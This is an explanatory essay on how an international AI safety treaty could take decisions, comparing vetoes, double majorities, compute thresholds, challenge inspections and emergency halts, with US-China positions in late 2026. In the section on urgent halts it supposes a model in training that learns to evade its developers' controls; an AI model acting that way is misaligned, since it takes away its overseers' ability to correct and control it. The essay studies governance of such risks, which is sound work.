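An AI safety agreement would limit how companies and governments develop the most capable models. The AI-developing states would bear most of the burden, since they would have to slow or stop some of their companies' work and let foreign inspectors into data centres. If the limits prevented a disaster, every country would gain, including those that had never built a frontier model and those that had not signed the agreement.

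A veto therefore has different consequences than it does in a fund, where a donor that blocks a budget simply keeps its money. A state that blocks a safety limit stays free to build AI, but its own people remain exposed to the risk along with everyone else.

### How recent proposals would take decisions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) propose the most detailed decision rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses people. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those above 10²².

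A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The main rules are:

- "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members."
- "Each member of the Executive Council has veto power over decisions by the CTB."
- "A challenge inspection requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council."
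- Amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council."

Other parties could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and, if the Council invited them, join its debates, but they would have no vote. Unlike amendments to the ozone treaty, amendments to the AI treaty would apparently bind these parties without their consent. A party that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

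Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement cannot work without the United States and China, and that it can respond faster if few states have to approve changes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would leave the main judgements to AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models. It describes AISIs as "best placed to specify and revise" the computing threshold above which the treaty would apply. If AISIs found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused".

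The recommendations include no vote among states and no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. Disagreement is likely because security restrictions may prevent an institute from fully testing models built in other countries. An American institute might clear a model that no Chinese body had been able to examine.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered who should decide when to relax limits on frontier AI. The signatories could vote on an extension at a conference, or a council of experts could decide, though governments may see a council as a loss of sovereignty. Finke recommended a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

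None of these proposals uses a double majority among many states, but the two-member Executive Council works like a concurrent majority with one state in each group.

### Tightening a threshold

The closest model for tightening a limit is the ozone treaty's adjustment vote. It requires two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of each group, and binds states that voted against it. In the earlier example of 12 AI-developing and 88 AI-using states, an adjustment would need 67 votes, including at least seven developers and 45 users. Without the separate majorities, 67 users could restrict the developers' work while giving up little themselves.

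Unlike a limit on ozone-depleting chemicals, a computing limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft treaty's limit. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit two years later.

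The draft would slow this process by restricting research into more efficient training, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue. If a state blocks a tighter limit, the existing limit may therefore become looser in practice. By contrast, when a proposed adjustment under the Montreal Protocol fails, the existing schedule of cuts still applies.

The parties could copy that feature by agreeing in advance that the computing limit will fall each year unless both groups vote to suspend the reduction. Any six developers, or any 34 states, could then keep the reduction in place. But nobody knows how quickly training methods will improve, so the schedule could turn out too strict or too lax.

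The timing of votes is another difficulty. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers recommended revisions as often as "every couple of months". A hundred governments could manage a yearly vote, but probably not one every couple of months. They could instead vote each year on an upper and a lower bound, and let technical staff adjust the threshold within those bounds.

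### The United States and China in one group

Requiring a majority among AI-developing states protects those states from AI-using states, but not the United States and China from each other. In the 100-state example, each of the two would need the support of five of the ten smaller developers to block an adjustment. The United States, six other developers and 60 users could adopt a limit that suited American companies and hurt Chinese ones. China could do the reverse with the same number of supporters.

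The United States and China are unlikely to have equal chances of finding allies. Finke's scenario assumes that China and NATO's 32 members sign the agreement. China would then be one of 33 signatories, and the developers other than the United States and China would all be American allies. Requiring a majority of developers would therefore give the United States some protection and China almost none.

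The size of the group also matters, as the next table shows.

| States in the developer group | Votes needed for a majority | Allies the United States or China needs to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 7 | 5 |

In a two-member body, a majority requirement gives each member a veto, which both would lose if a third member joined. Scher and colleagues avoid this by requiring consensus, so any state that joined their Executive Council would also gain a veto. Adding members to make the Council more representative would therefore make decisions harder to reach.

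A version of the GEF's rule could weight votes by computing power instead of contributions, much as the ozone treaty once weighted votes by chemical consumption. With a 60 percent threshold, a state with more than 40 percent of the computing power could block a decision alone. This might give a veto to the United States but not to China. Weighting votes this way would also reward governments for building the capacity that the agreement was meant to restrain. Basing the weights on each state's computing power in a fixed year would remove that incentive, but a country that expected to catch up would have reason to object.

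The simplest solution is to give the United States and China a veto each, in addition to the double majority. An adjustment in the 100-state example would then need the support of both countries, five other developers and 60 users. The smaller developers could no longer help impose a limit on either power.

A veto also lets each power demand something in return for its consent. For example, China could ask for access to better American chips before agreeing to a lower limit, and the United States could ask for trade concessions.

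The effect of a veto depends on whether the agreement expires. Under the draft treaty, which has no end date, either power could use its veto to keep the limits from being relaxed. If the agreement expired unless the parties renewed it, as in one of Finke's options, either power could end the limits by refusing to renew them, so the veto would favour the state that wanted to build faster.

### Accepting an inspection finding

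Whether a data centre contains undeclared chips is a question of fact, but governments may vote more on their alliances than on the evidence. Under the ozone rule, the United States and five other developers could reject an accurate finding against an American company. Under the GEF's rule, which counts abstentions as refusals, a finding could fail just because many governments abstained to avoid offending Washington or Beijing.

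Under the draft treaty, any party may request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. But the draft does not require a Council member to stand aside when it is the suspect, so a veto would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites and rulings that they had violated the treaty.

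Scher and colleagues based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a very different voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The draft relies instead on intelligence and the threat of retaliation to restrain the United States and China. Each would run its own verification programme and receive all the information that the technical body collected. If a party had credible evidence of dangerous work, it could act without the Council's prior approval, first through measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military strikes. The Council would review the action.

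A double majority would be more useful for rejecting an inspectors' finding than for approving one. The finding could stand unless both groups voted to reject it, much like a recommended mining application at the Seabed Authority. In the 100-state example, rejecting a finding would take 67 votes, including at least seven from developers and 45 from users. States could then vote separately on how to respond to the violation.

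This would give inspectors a lot of power, which is easier to justify when they count chips than when they judge whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon.

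For judgements like these, experts could publish a range of estimates and explain their disagreements, as the ozone treaty's panel does for funding needs. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, which is a more suitable question for a vote.

### An urgent halt

If inspectors discovered in June that a model in training had learned to evade its developers' controls, under GEF procedure the Council would normally wait until December to vote on a motion to halt the work. Even a special meeting usually requires four weeks' notice. AI developers release models weeks apart, so a company could finish the model and release its successor before the regular vote.

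The draft treaty gives emergency powers to the technical body, which could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. Its director-general could also immediately lower the computing limits for up to 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. Keeping the lower limits for longer would require the Executive Council's approval.

The veto is again the weak point, because each Council member can overrule the technical body. The provision on pauses makes no exception to this, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause on an American company. The draft is stricter before training starts, when any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

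A double-majority vote is too slow to start a halt, but it could determine how long one lasts. The next table compares two rules for what happens after the first 30 days, assuming all 100 states vote.

| Rule after 30 days | Who can end the halt | Who can prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless both groups extend it | Any six developers, or any 34 states | 67 states, including seven developers and 45 users |
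| It continues unless both groups lift it | 67 states, including seven developers and 45 users | Any six developers, or any 34 states |

Under the first rule, a group of developers could wait for the halt to end. The second rule is safer if the danger is real, but it would let rivals hold a company back for commercial or military reasons. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month halt that applied only to American companies could use up most of that lead. Rivals would gain less from prolonging a halt if it covered every training run of the same kind in every country.

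Any halt also depends on someone reporting the danger. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Two months later, their public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

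### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The US and China are pursuing safety talks with each other, in which each has a veto even without a voting rule. At a summit in Washington in September, they created a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this phrase from both governments' statements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

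In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead.

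The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

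Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Given its position, the United States is unlikely to accept an agreement in which other states could outvote it. China's position is harder to infer. It accepted an equal vote in WAICO, but it would have much more to lose from a vote that could restrict Chinese developers.

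### The case for giving AI-using states a vote

AI-using states would share the harm if a frontier model caused a catastrophe. Both Finke and Scher et al. treat the most serious risks as threats to all of humanity. If two powers ran the treaty, most of the world's people would depend on limits that their governments could neither tighten nor defend. A vote would give those governments a reason to regard the limits as their own.

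Cooperation between the United States and China also has practical value. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and expected another developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere.

Developers could move to countries outside the agreement. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. A country with money, electricity and access to chips could therefore become a refuge for restricted work fairly quickly, which gives it leverage similar to what India and China had in the ozone talks.

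But few AI-using states are in that position, and the great powers could deal with them separately. The draft treaty would offer them security and supervised access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a possible alternative. That might be enough to make governments sign, but it would be less effective at making them report smuggled chips or protect whistleblowers, which requires continuing effort from their officials.

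### The case against, and the replies

Adding voters could cause delay. This is a good reason to keep AI-using states, and most developers, out of decisions about urgent halts and individual inspections. It is a weaker objection to a yearly vote on thresholds, because governments have time to consult and the existing limit stays in force in the meantime.

A more serious problem is that AI-using states might trade safety votes for benefits. Many of them need computing power and training now, while the risks of a higher threshold are uncertain and shared with everyone else. In the 100-state example, a developer that wanted to block a tighter limit could offer cheap access to its models in return for 33 votes. Providing that access might cost little compared with the profits from a more powerful model.

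The great powers could also bargain with their votes, and each could use a veto without persuading anyone else. But 88 more voters would give developers more opportunities to buy a blocking minority.

One way to limit this would be to require AI-using states' approval only for relaxing a threshold. The developers could then tighten thresholds by themselves, and nobody could stop them by buying users' votes. To relax a threshold under the ozone rule, all 12 developers together would still need the votes of 55 of the 88 users. Buying 55 votes would be harder than buying 33, and harder to hide.

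The drawback is that developers might refuse strict limits they could not easily reverse. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change quickly and thinks they will want a plausible way out. A right to withdraw would help, though a long notice period or the loss of a state's chips would make it less reassuring. If withdrawal were easy, the users' veto would have little force against a major power.

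### Making benefits depend on compliance

A safety agreement could offer AI-using states benefits in return for accepting its limits and inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single agency to set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, including skills and computing infrastructure. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and also promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

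Scholefield and colleagues considered benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining. In one proposal they reviewed, states that met international standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with non-parties. The draft treaty on superintelligence would go further by requiring parties to accept monitoring and barring non-parties from operating clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

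*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a milder combination of long-term help with skills and regulation, reviews of each state's compliance, and damage to the international reputation of states that break the rules.

The ozone fund offers some evidence that a body run jointly by donors and recipients can withhold benefits. Its Executive Committee cut previously agreed funding over the CFC-11 emissions, even though recipients hold half the seats.

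Such a penalty would have little effect on the United States or China, which would provide most of the benefits in an AI agreement. AI-using states could reasonably object to being the only ones penalized. The agreement would need a comparable penalty for developers, such as losing access to other members' chips or markets, and neither country should be able to veto a penalty against itself.

Withholding help could also make compliance worse. A country that loses funding for its regulators may be less able to find an illegal data centre. It would be safer to suspend computing credits or access to new models first, and keep paying for inspectors and incident teams.

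Recipients may also want their obligations to depend on funding, as in the ozone treaty, which temporarily shields countries from non-compliance procedures if they report inadequate help. A similar clause in an AI agreement could leave a dangerous site unsupervised because donors had paid too little. The agreement could instead give underfunded recipients more time to write regulations or build institutions, while keeping the limits on training and the duty to admit inspectors in force.

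If one body voted on both grants and safety limits, donors could use the grants to influence safety votes. Separate bodies would make this harder, but they would still need a way to link benefits to compliance. Members could agree at the start which benefits a state would lose after a confirmed violation and how it could regain them. They would be more likely to agree on fair terms then than after one of them had been accused.
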